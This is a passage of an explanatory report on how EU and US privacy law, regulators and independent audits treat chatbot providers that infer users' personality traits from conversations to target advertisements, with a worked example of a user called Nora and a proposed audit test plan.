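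The Digital Omnibus, a separate package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, could loosen the GDPR. It would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act to reduce companies' costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

The proposal most relevant to inferred traits would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Information would not count as personal data for a company merely because another organisation could link it to a person. Nora's chatbot provider knows whose score it holds, so little would change for its own profiling. But the provider might send a marketing firm the code "user 58213" with the label "low extraversion". If the firm had no realistic way to identify that user, it could argue that the GDPR does not apply to its use of the label.

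The member states rejected this change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council's position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the Commission's version would significantly narrow what counts as personal data. The Council would also drop the consent requirement for some cookies, such as those that measure audiences or keep a device secure. White does not list personalized advertising among these exceptions.

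Parliament has not agreed on its position, and the final negotiations cannot start until it does. *Ranking*, by noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy. In early December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The GDPR's current definition of personal data therefore still applies.

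### Enforcement so far

No EU regulator is known to have penalised a company for using chatbot conversations to choose advertisements. One likely reason is that Meta and OpenAI have so far withheld this kind of personalisation from EU users. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence of whether regulators would accept the practice.

The closest precedents involve social networks. In October 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined LinkedIn €310 million for analysing members' behaviour and targeting advertisements at them without a valid legal basis. It rejected LinkedIn's reliance on consent, legitimate interest and contract. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act because Facebook and Instagram users had to choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. Neither authority had to show that users had bought anything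 harmful or that the companies had inferred personality correctly.

A regulator could use the same approach against Nora's provider. To show that the provider lacked valid consent, it would need the consent screen, the privacy notice and records of how the system used her messages. To apply the AI Act's ban on manipulation, it would also have to show that the advertisement distorted her decision and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely.

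## United States law on inferred traits: California and the gaps in federal protection

If Nora lived in Sacramento instead of Vienna, her chatbot's provider could estimate her extraversion from her messages and use the score to sell cabin advertisements without asking for her consent. The United States has no general privacy statute like the GDPR. The best-known state law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018, would let her see the score but would largely leave the provider free to use it for advertising on its own service.

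### Inferences as personal information

The CCPA was the first US law to include inferences in its definition of personal information, according to Blanke (2022). The current text covers inferences used to create a profile of someone's "preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions" and other attributes (copied in AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)*, 2025). A stored extraversion score clearly fits this definition. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, California's attorney general and a deputy, Bonta and Lee (2022), note that the legislature had Cambridge Analytica's personality quiz in mind when it passed the act.

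The act applies only to businesses that meet at least one of three tests: they have annual revenue above $25 million (adjusted for inflation); they buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 people or households; or they earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. The second test covers only people whose data a business buys, sells or shares, so a chatbot company with two million users and $10 million in revenue would fall outside the act if it kept their data to itself.

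### Asking to see the score

A member of the California Assembly asked the attorney general whether people's right to see their data includes inferences that a company generates itself. Bonta and Lee answered that it does if the company drew the inference from the kinds of information the act lists, such as online activity or purchases, and uses it to build a profile of the person. Nora's score meets both conditions. The right would not cover a full postal code that a shop works out to deliver a parcel and then deletes, because the shop doesn't use it to build a profile.

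Bonta and Lee concluded that the act covers information collected "about" a consumer, not just from them. They therefore rejected the argument that a company needn't disclose an inference because it generates the inference and does not "collect" it. A company may keep its algorithm secret, but it has to disclose its inferences about each person unless it can show that they are trade secrets. The opinion guides courts but doesn't bind them.

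The distinction that gives Nora access to the score may prevent her from having it deleted, because the right to delete covers only information that a business collected from her. She can have her message about the party deleted, but the provider could argue that it produced the score itself. She can also ask the provider to correct inaccurate information, but that would not help her here because its estimate of 2.3 is almost the same as her questionnaire score of 2.33.

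Since 2025, the act has recognised that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. This weakens the argument that a trait is not personal information unless a database has a field for it. But the act also directs regulators to spare people technical data that would not be useful to them, so a company might not disclose the unexplained numbers in which a recommender encodes a trait. The company also has nothing to disclose if its system immediately discards a search query that describes Nora's temperament.

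### Sensitive information and messages to a chatbot

California's list of sensitive personal information includes health, religious beliefs, sexual orientation, racial origin and precise location, but not personality. As in Europe, a low extraversion score is probably ordinary personal data unless a company uses it as a proxy for a health condition.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1223* (2024) added "neural data" to the list. The term covers measurements of a person's nervous system, but not information inferred from other sources. A headset's recording of Nora's brain activity at a party would be sensitive, but an estimate of her temperament from what she wrote about the party would not, even if it revealed more about her.

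The contents of mail, email and text messages are sensitive "unless the business is the intended recipient of the communication". If Nora texts her brother that she dreads the party, the text is sensitive information for a company that obtains it. If she types the same sentence to a chatbot, the provider can argue that it was the intended recipient, or that a chat is not a text message at all. The exception makes sense for a shop that must read customers' emails to answer them, but it fits poorly when people use a chatbot as a confidant. The provider's argument is weaker if Nora connects her email account, because her friends wrote their emails to her. A chat can also be sensitive because of its subject, such as her health.

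The act gives people a right to limit the use of their sensitive information to certain purposes, mainly providing the service they asked for, but it does not generally require consent even for this information. Companies do not have to offer this right if they do not collect or process the information to infer characteristics about people. A provider that searches health-related chats for signs of personality could hardly claim that exemption.

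### The opt-out and a company's own chats

Californians can tell a business not to sell their personal information or share it for "cross-context behavioral advertising", which is advertising based on what a person does across other companies' services or separately branded ones. Both selling and sharing require the business to pass data to a third party, and the definition of a third party excludes the business the person is knowingly using.

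| What happens to Nora's data | Does her opt-out stop it? |
|---|---|
| The provider uses her chats to choose an advertisement below its own answer | No, because no third party receives her data |
| The provider sells her score and email address to the cabin company | Yes, this is a sale |
| The provider gives her score to an advertising network for use on other sites | Yes, this is sharing |
| One company uses chats with its assistant to choose advertisements on its social network | Probably not, unless a separate company counts as a third party |
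| A travel company uploads her email address so that the chatbot can show her its advertisement | Yes, but she has to opt out with the travel company |

The first row describes the main way chatbots now choose advertisements. The opt-out was designed for a market in which companies passed data to one another, but a chatbot provider with enough data of its own does not need to.

The act's definition of "nonpersonalized advertising" has a similar weakness. It covers advertising based solely on information from the current interaction, other than precise location. If the system infers Nora's introversion from a single long chat and shows her the quiet cabin, that advertisement may count as nonpersonalized, because the definition depends on where the information came from and not on what the company inferred from it.

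Nora's best remaining argument is that California also requires companies to use data only in ways that are necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it, or to a compatible purpose. She could argue that advertising based on her temperament is not compatible with helping her decline an invitation. The provider would point to its privacy notice and to the long history of free services that carry advertising. How regulators would apply the rule to a trait score is an open question.

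If she is right, the provider would need consent, which California defines almost as strictly as Europe does. Accepting general terms of use is not enough, nor is a click obtained through a manipulative design. This definition seldom protects adults, though, because the act rarely requires their consent. Nora cannot sue over her score, because the act allows private lawsuits only for certain data breaches. She would have to rely on the attorney general or the state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA).

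### Risk assessments and automated decisions

New CCPA regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026, require companies to assess the risks of six activities before starting them (Francis and Gluck, 2025, *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*). Two of these involve inferring attributes such as preferences, predispositions and behaviour. One applies when a company systematically observes its workers, students or applicants. The other applies when it infers these attributes from someone's presence in a sensitive location, such as a clinic, so neither covers inferences from a customer's questions to a chatbot about holidays.

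The provider may still need an assessment for another reason, because selling or sharing data requires one, as does processing sensitive information. A chatbot provider can hardly avoid processing such information if users discuss their health. In one of the regulations' examples, the company behind a budgeting app plans to judge users' reliability from their finances and show them payday loan advertisements on other websites. The company needs an assessment because it will share their data. That reason would not apply if it showed them the same loans inside its own app, although the loans would be just as risky.

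An earlier draft would have closed this gap by covering profiling for behavioural advertising, including advertising based on what people do within a company's own service. The CPPA removed this part of the risk-assessment rules "to simplify implementation for businesses at this time", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. The agency also removed this profiling from the rules on automated decisions, which would have given people a right to opt out. It had therefore considered cases like Nora's and decided not to cover them yet.

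When an assessment is required, a company must state its purpose specifically, so "to improve our services" is not enough. A provider that estimates personality for advertising would therefore have to say so in writing. The company must also identify the minimum data it needs and weigh the benefits against harms such as coercion, financial loss and psychological harm. However, Francis and Gluck point out that the report the authorities can demand need not include the harms or benefits the company identified. Regulators could then see the purpose and the safeguards but not how the company judged the risk to users.

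Companies also have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that began before the regulations took effect. They then have until 1 April 2028 to submit a summary and confirm that they did the assessments, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). In December 2026, the agency therefore can't yet expect routine filings that would show how many chatbot companies infer traits.

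The rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They give people notice, an explanation and, with exceptions, a way to opt out when technology decides without real human involvement whether they get a loan, housing, education, work or healthcare. The rules expressly exclude advertising, so they do not apply if Nora's score only determines whether she sees a cabin company's advertisement. But they count temporary places to sleep as housing, so they might apply if the company's software refused her booking because of her score.

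### The FTC's powers and its chatbot study

Federal protection depends mainly on the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices in every state. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If the provider promised never to use chats for advertising and then used Nora's, a deception case would be fairly simple to make. The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica also rested on false statements. If the provider discloses the practice in its privacy notice, the case is much harder to make.

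A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Nora could hardly avoid a score she didn't know about, but a cabin advertisement causes no substantial injury. Offers that exploit a compulsive gambler could meet all three conditions. As under the European AI Act, the result depends more on the harm than on the inference. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of these general rules, so they deter less than the GDPR does.

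In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* lists the companies as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Two of the FTC's questions bear directly on advertising: how the companies make money from users' engagement, and how they use or share personal information from conversations. In its resolution authorising the study, the FTC warned that children may confide in a chatbot that talks like a friend, and that companies may then sell or exploit what they learn.

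The study can reveal practices that outsiders cannot see, but it is not a case against any company and sets no rules. It focuses on children and companion chatbots, not on adults like Nora who use a general assistant. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave companies 45 days to reply, so the original deadline passed before Meta and OpenAI began choosing advertisements from conversations. Answers given by then could describe plans for such advertising, but not how it works in practice.

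### Personalized prices

A trait score could also affect what Nora pays. If she values quiet more than others do, a company might charge her $150 for a cabin that costs them $140. The FTC calls prices based on personal data "surveillance pricing". In January 2025, its staff published early findings on companies that sell pricing tools and advice, which had worked with at least 250 clients, including grocery and clothing retailers. Their tools could use data such as location, browsing history, abandoned shopping carts and mouse movements to set prices or decide which products people see first.

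The findings show that such tools exist and have customers, but not how many people paid more, and they document no prices based on Big Five scores. Many of the staff's examples were hypothetical, partly to protect the companies' confidential information. Two commissioners objected that the agency had published the findings before completing the study.

Since November 2025, New York has generally required businesses that set a price using an algorithm and a customer's personal data to display "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" beside the price. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1,000. A retailers' association argued that the law violated its members' freedom of speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

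Nora would learn from the notice that her data affected the price, but not which data, or whether she is paying more or less than other people. A company can also raise what she spends without personalizing any price. Suppose it offers everyone a basic cabin for $90 and a secluded one for $140, but lists the secluded one first for people with low extraversion scores. If Nora books the secluded cabin without seeing the basic one, she spends $50 more, and New York's law requires no notice because each cabin has the same price for everyone. Her rights under the CCPA don't help either. A business can't charge her more for using her privacy rights, but the law does not ban personalized prices in general.

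### Stricter state laws and chatbot rules

Many other states have general privacy laws, and most share California's main gap. They let people opt out of targeted advertising, but usually exclude advertising based on activity within a company's own websites and apps. They also let people opt out of profiling, but often only for decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. Some states have stricter rules for sensitive data or particular chatbots:

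| State | Rule | Does it cover Nora's cabin advertisement? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Companies generally need consent to use inferences that indicate attributes such as health, religion or sexual orientation | Not if the score indicates only introversion |
| Maryland | Companies may not sell sensitive data, and may use it only when strictly necessary for a product the person requested | Only if her messages or score reveal something sensitive |
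| Washington | Health data include health information inferred from other data, and people can sue | Only if the company uses the score to identify a health condition |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots may not use what people type to choose or customise advertisements, except for the chatbot itself | Yes, if she uses a mental health chatbot |

Washington's law covers health data inferred from proxies. If a company infers anxiety from Nora's harmless questions about holidays and parties, the result is health data even though she never mentioned her health. Utah's law on mental health chatbots goes further, because it restricts the wording of an advertisement as well as the choice of product. A mental health chatbot could not show Nora "No small talk" and her brother "Room for eight friends" based on their messages. But the law does not cover a general assistant merely because someone confides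 in it. Other chatbot laws, such as California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, deal mainly with self-harm and with making clear to users that they are talking to a machine.

### Opt-out or opt-in

Businesses generally prefer opt-out rules. They argue that personalized advertising pays for free services, that constant requests for consent annoy people, and that people who object can still opt out. Small companies also find it harder than large platforms to obtain consent, because fewer people know them. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) objected to the draft regulations on different grounds, arguing that they exceeded the agency's legal authority and interfered with the legislature and governor's efforts to balance the regulation of automated decisions.

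Privacy advocates prefer opt-in rules because people cannot refuse a practice they don't know about, and few have time to search every company's settings. The default matters most for people who never make a choice. Suppose 10 of 100 users want trait-based offers, 10 refuse them, and 80 never open the settings, so their preferences are unknown. An opt-out rule would allow the company to profile 90 people, compared with 10 under an opt-in rule.

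Opt-in consent is easier to justify for trait scores than for ordinary interests, because people are less likely to notice targeting by trait and object to it. A rule could require opt-in consent for trait scores but allow advertisements based on interests unless people opt out, which would preserve much of the revenue that businesses want to protect.

From January 2027, California will require browsers to offer a setting that automatically tells websites not to sell or share a person's data. This will save Nora from opting out on every site, but her chatbot's provider could obey the signal and still use her chats to choose the cabin advertisement.

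## Audits of trait-inference and advertising systems

Nora cannot tell from the cabin advertisement whether her chatbot's provider estimated her personality, and a regulator would have to test the system to find out. An audit is a systematic test of such a system. The provider may audit its own system or hire a firm to do it, and outsiders sometimes audit it without permission. Depending on their access, auditors can examine how the system infers traits, what targeting options it offers, how it delivers advertisements or how it affects users.

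Targeting options are the easiest to examine because anybody can open an advertiser's account. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) recount in *Discrimination through optimization* how the news organisation ProPublica placed housing advertisements on Facebook in 2016 that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". Facebook then banned some of these options for housing advertisements and later removed others, such as age and gender, for housing, job and credit advertisements. The same check would reveal little about personality targeting, because advertisers can reach introverts without an "introverts" option, as Matz and colleagues did through "Stargate" and "Computers".

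The effect on users is the hardest to examine, because the auditor needs a comparable group of people who did not receive the targeted offers. No known audit has made this comparison for offers based on personality.

### Testing the inference

*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) tested Humantic AI and Crystal, two services that estimate job applicants' personality from their résumés and LinkedIn profiles. Both score people on DiSC, a model with four traits (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness), and Humantic AI also gives Big Five scores. Crystal claimed to be 80% accurate and Humantic AI 80% to 100%, but neither explained how it had measured this. The DiSC website advises against using DiSC scores to screen applicants.

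The researchers tested whether a person's score stayed the same after changes unrelated to personality, since a score that shifts with such changes is a poor measure of personality. They could not inspect the models and did not give applicants a personality questionnaire. They collected résumés and LinkedIn addresses from 94 graduate students in technical subjects, made versions of each résumé that differed in one feature, and submitted them between November 2020 and September 2021. Subscriptions to the two services cost about $3,000.

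For each trait, they calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which measures how closely both sets rank the applicants in the same order. They required at least 0.90, a common minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals. A correlation of 0.80 is usually considered enough for comparing groups. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the traits.

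| What differed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.177 to 0.712 |
| Same résumé, scored a month later | Identical scores | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile, scored again after 7 to 10 months | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

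Crystal gave two people a steadiness score of around 30 when they submitted plain text and around 60 when they submitted a PDF. Two other people's scores moved in the opposite direction. With Humantic AI, extraversion had the lowest correlation after a LinkedIn link was added, and applicants' rankings with and without the link were almost unrelated. The researchers scored these two versions about four months apart, but the delay is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because extraversion scores for unchanged résumés still correlated at 0.962 after 31 days. The last row is weaker evidence of a fault, since people may have edited their profiles in the meantime.

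Humantic AI apparently looked up the LinkedIn profile and did not use the résumé. It also stored the link between the profile and the applicant's email address. When the researchers submitted a blank document containing only an email address that had earlier appeared beside a LinkedIn link, the service returned the same personality profile. In one case it linked an applicant's LinkedIn profile to the email address of one of the applicant's references. Humantic AI's opt-out form did not appear to work. A company that combines chats, purchases and uploaded customer lists by email address could make similar mistakes about Nora, and she would have no reason to suspect that her score described someone else.

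Stability tests are easier to run because they don't require knowing people's true scores, but stable scores can still be wrong, as GPT-4.1 mini's were in the Kent State interviews. Rhea and colleagues' sample was also narrow, and both products may have changed since 2021. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to cooperate. The researchers declined because they wanted to stay independent, and so gave up possible access to the model and its data.

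### Testing delivery with paired advertisements

An advertiser sets the target audience for an advertisement, and the platform chooses which members of that audience see it. The platform's choice also causes divergent delivery in advertising experiments. To isolate it, Ali and colleagues ran Facebook advertisements that differed only in content, at the same time and with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy. The advertisements therefore faced the same competition from other advertisers, and any difference in who saw them had to come from how Facebook's system treated the content or from how users reacted to it.

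One pair of advertisements, for bodybuilding and cosmetics, targeted adults of any gender in the United States. On average, the audience was more than 75% male for the bodybuilding advertisement and more than 90% female for the cosmetics one. The picture affected this split far more than the headline or text did. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, without a matching change in men's and women's click rates.

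To rule out users' reactions as the cause of differences in who saw the advertisements, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. The advertisements targeted all US adults. Those with stereotypically male pictures reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for those with stereotypically female pictures, whether or not people could see the pictures. Facebook's system had evidently classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

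Facebook reports the gender of an advertisement's audience but not their race. To infer race, Ali and colleagues used public voter records from North Carolina, which list it. They uploaded a list of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, so they could infer people's race from Facebook's report on where they saw the advertisement. They had to exclude the roughly 10% of deliveries that fell outside these regions.

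In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job advertisements, 85% female for supermarket cashier advertisements, and 75% Black for taxi job advertisements. For housing advertisements, the share of Black users ranged from 51% to 72%. The researchers ran each housing advertisement twice, swapping the regions, so that local preferences would not be mistaken for racial differences. They did not do this for the job advertisements, so the racial figures for jobs are somewhat less reliable than the gender figures.

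When the researchers raised only the daily budget, from $1 to $50, the share of men in the audience fell from over 55% to under 45%, probably because women cost more to reach. An auditor comparing an advertisement for a quiet cabin with one for a party hostel must therefore give both the same budget.

### Changes since 2019

In June 2022, Meta settled a US government lawsuit over discrimination in housing advertisements. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms* case page. The system compares the people to whom an advertisement was shown with the people who could have seen it:

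variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience but 40% of the people shown the advertisement are men and 60% are women, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. When the variance is too large, the system changes Meta's bids to show the advertisement to more people in the underrepresented group or fewer in the other.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system by running the same advertisements with and without a "housing" declaration, which switches it on. They advertised products such as golf and hair care because advertisers must declare real housing advertisements. In all 18 comparisons by race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. They could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they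 estimated them from the average results with the system on, which may make the system look somewhat better than it is. With the system on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the price of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where its effect was much weaker. The audience for a hair product advertisement was 60% to 65% Black without the system, 43% to 44% when the advertisement was declared as housing, and 55% to 60% when it was declared as a job or credit advertisement.

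The settlement also required an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and pays. Guidehouse recalculated the variance from totals Meta supplied, but ran no test advertisements and had no access to Meta's internal data. Even a correct calculation can hide unequal reach, because the variance is based on how many times an advertisement is shown, not how many people see it. An advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman would have a variance of zero if the eligible audience were half men and half women. According to a Justice Department announcement, court oversight was to run until 27 June 2026, and it is unclear what Meta has changed since.

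Delivery audits also depend on knowing which group each person belongs to. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally. The advertisements had gone disproportionately to users whom Google labelled male. But Google infers many of these labels from browsing, and it labels some users "unknown", a group that probably includes more poor and non-binary people. The researchers therefore gave unknown users a share of the budget instead of excluding them. Auditing personality targeting is harder because neither voter records nor advertising accounts list anyone's extraversion, and an audit that used the platform's inferred scores would only test the system against its own inferences.

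### What advertisements reveal about the people who see them

If a platform shows different advertisements to different people, someone who sees a user's advertisements may be able to infer things about that user. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 435,314 advertisements that 891 Australian Facebook users saw between 2021 and 2023. The users answered questions about themselves and installed a browser plugin that recorded the advertisements.

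A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, described each advertisement. For each browsing session, it then guessed six of the user's attributes from the descriptions and summarised its reasons. Finally, it combined each user's summaries into one profile. Chen and colleagues found that the model mostly beat guesses based on Australian census and election data, but their volunteers were unlike the general population. For party preference, one set of these guesses was always the Liberal–National coalition, which only 3% of the volunteers preferred.

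A stricter comparison is to give everyone the most common answer among the volunteers themselves, which can be calculated from the published make-up of the sample:

| Attribute | Model's accuracy | Always giving the sample's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9% | 63.5% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 41.2% | 20.8% |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 9.1% | 16.5% |
| Education (three levels) | 44.9% | 42.0% |
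| Employment (three classes) | 62.0% | 56.7% |
| Party preference (five answers) | 39.9% | 37.1% |

The advertisements clearly contained information about age and gender. Compared with always giving the most common answer, the model did slightly better on education, employment and party, and worse on income. However, it identified some people outside the largest group, which a constant answer can never do. Its average F1 across the five party answers was 24%, compared with about 11% for always answering "Labor".

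Six people and some newer models judged the same 100 sessions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about education in 51% of sessions and about employment in 53%, compared with 34% and 38% for people. On gender, GPT-5 was right in 76% of sessions and people in 74%. The best model got party preference right in 32% of sessions and people in 25%, but always answering "Labor" would have been right in about 37%. The comparison was uneven because people looked at the original pictures while the models read structured descriptions.

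The method is a threat because it is cheap. Processing 100 sessions with Gemini 2.0 Flash took 138 seconds and cost about 18 cents, whereas a person needed two hours, which would cost $40 at the wage the researchers assumed. They warn that an ordinary browser extension, such as a coupon finder, could collect ads without arousing suspicion. In UNSW Media's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026), Chen advises people to limit extensions' permissions and use privacy settings, but adds that users cannot fully solve the problem themselves.

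The participants were volunteers who used Facebook on computers, so the results may differ for phones and other platforms. The study did not test personality, but an auditor could do so by giving plugin users Soto and John's questionnaire and checking whether the advertisements they see predict their extraversion. If they did, the delivery system would be showing introverts and extraverts different advertisements, whether or not anyone had set it to do so.

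### Official audits, archives and impact assessments

Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that auditors assess compliance to "a reasonable level of assurance", which is less than certainty. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the audit report must describe what the auditors examined, their methods and main findings, and any parts they could not audit.

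Auditors published the first reports under the EU's Digital Services Act in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's report on TikTok. The duties it considers include offering a recommender that does not use profiling and not showing minors advertisements based on profiling. An auditor can check both duties, as well as the act's ban on advertising based on special-category data, without testing whether adults with low extraversion scores see different offers. Official auditors can demand much more data than Ali or Rhea had, but they have no specific duty to run that test.

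The same companies must keep a public archive of their advertisements. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that each entry must show whether the advertiser targeted particular groups, the main parameters it used, and how many people saw the advertisement, broken down by country or targeted group. The archive should therefore show when an advertiser selected "low extraversion", but if the advertiser selected all adults in Austria and the platform's system found the introverts, the entry would show only adults in Austria. A researcher might still find the "No small talk" and "Room for eight friends" versions and suspect that somebody wrote them for different personalities.

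An advertising archive is useful only if researchers can search it. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, reports that one of the three violations concerned X's advertising archive, which was unreliable and not transparent enough. X had 90 working days to fix the archive, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

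The GDPR requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The company must describe the processing and its purpose, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the safeguards against them. Under European regulators' guidelines, processing that meets two of nine criteria usually requires an assessment. The criteria include profiling and large-scale processing, and a provider that scores the personality of millions of chatbot users would meet both.

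The assessment covers design decisions that outsiders cannot see, so Rhea and colleagues stress that an external audit cannot replace one. But the company writes the assessment itself and doesn't have to publish it. The company must consult the regulator beforehand only if it concludes that a high risk remains despite its safeguards.

### "Why am I seeing this ad?"

Facebook introduced its "Why am I seeing this ad?" notice in 2014. According to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), the notice lists the advertiser's targeting choices, such as interests, location or an uploaded customer list. In 2023, Meta added a section on the user's activity. Machine-learning models similar to those that deliver the ads select which activity to display, so the section is an estimate of which activity influenced the ad shown.

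Before the 2023 change, research by Andreou and colleagues, cited by Ali and colleagues, found Facebook's explanations incomplete and sometimes misleading. Google's notices on YouTube appear to be more specific. *Marketing to Children Through Online Targeted Advertising* (2023) calls them "quite precise" and gives the example "Estimate of your housing occupancy status by Google", although it did not fully audit them. A platform can therefore tell users what it has inferred about them, and a notice that read "Estimate of your extraversion by this service" would be just as easy to display.

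Whether any of these official sources would expose personality targeting depends on whether the company has given the trait a name:

| Source | The company stores "low extraversion" and targets it | The system learns the pattern and nobody names it |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act audit | Probably, if the auditor traces how the platform selects recipients | Only if the auditor tests for it |
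| Advertisement archive | Yes, if the entry is complete | No, though the wording may be a clue |
| Impact assessment | Yes, but users may never see it | Only if the company tests for it |
| Notice to the user | Yes, if the notice is complete | No, though it may list some of the activity involved |

A company can fill in every form truthfully and still show introverts different offers. To detect this, an auditor has to measure people's personality independently and compare the results with the offers the system shows them.

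### A test plan for a trait-targeting system

Suppose an auditor wants to examine the chatbot that Nora uses. The auditor recruits volunteers who agree to fill in the 60-statement questionnaire and share their data, and then runs five tests:

| Test | What the auditor compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Inferred scores with questionnaire scores | Volunteers' stored scores, or permission to run the model on their chats |
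| Stability | Scores for the same person after irrelevant changes | Permission to run the model repeatedly |
| Error by group | Wrong labels by age, gender and language | The same scores, plus volunteers' answers about themselves |
| Delivery | Offers shown to introverts and extraverts | Volunteers' accounts and a record of the advertisements they see |
| Outcomes | Effects of trait-based offers and of offers chosen without traits | The company's cooperation, or an order from a regulator |

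The validity test must use people whose data did not train the model. With 100 volunteers, a measured correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.47. With 1,000, the interval would be about 0.24 to 0.36. Volunteers can request their stored scores under the GDPR and donate them, but if the system keeps no separate score, the auditor has to move on to the delivery test.

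To test whether trait scores are stable, the auditor could change the file format of a chat history, remove names and email addresses, or score odd and even weeks separately. Removing names should hardly change a score. Odd and even weeks contain different conversations, so lower agreement between their scores is acceptable, especially if the company uses the scores only to choose large audiences.

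Error rates can differ between groups even when the overall correlation is good. Suppose that, according to the questionnaire, 200 native speakers and 200 non-native speakers among the volunteers are not introverts. If the system labels 30 of the native speakers and 60 of the non-native speakers as introverts, its error rates are 15% and 30%. The difference might arise because the model treats short sentences as a sign of introversion. The auditor should calculate these rates at the cutoff the company uses, since a different cutoff can change the result.

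In the delivery test, volunteers all ask the chatbot the same question, such as what to do on a long weekend, and record the advertisement they see. If the chatbot lets users turn personalization off, as ChatGPT does, the auditor randomly assigns half of the volunteers to do so. If introverts see more quiet offers than extraverts only when personalization is on, the system is using stored information related to extraversion. If 40% of introverts and 30% of extraverts see quiet offers with personalization on, the auditor would need about 350 of each in that group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An interest in hiking could produce the same difference, so the auditor should also ask volunteers about their interests and check whether extraversion still predicts the offers among people with similar interests.

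Ali and colleagues' paired advertisements would be harder to adapt to ChatGPT, because the auditor would have to upload separate lists of introverts and extraverts, each matching at least 25,000 users, OpenAI's minimum.

The outcome test matters most for products that can cause serious harm, such as gambling and loans. The company randomly assigns consenting customers to receive offers chosen using trait information or using the current topic alone. Independent researchers ask the customers beforehand about gambling problems, debt and loneliness, and keep the answers from the company so it cannot use them for targeting. Over the following months, the researchers compare the two groups' losses, missed bills, refunds and regret, and stop the trial early if one group is doing clearly worse.

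Harm is much easier to detect when a trial focuses on vulnerable people. The trial in the earlier gambling example needed about 40,000 people in each group because the offers harmed only 1% of customers. If the offers instead caused the same extra loss of £2,000 a year for 20% of the customers who show signs of a gambling problem, average losses among those customers would rise by £400, and about 130 people in each group would be enough. Real gambling losses are more uneven than this calculation assumes, so a trial would need more people, but a large betting company could still find enough among its own customers.
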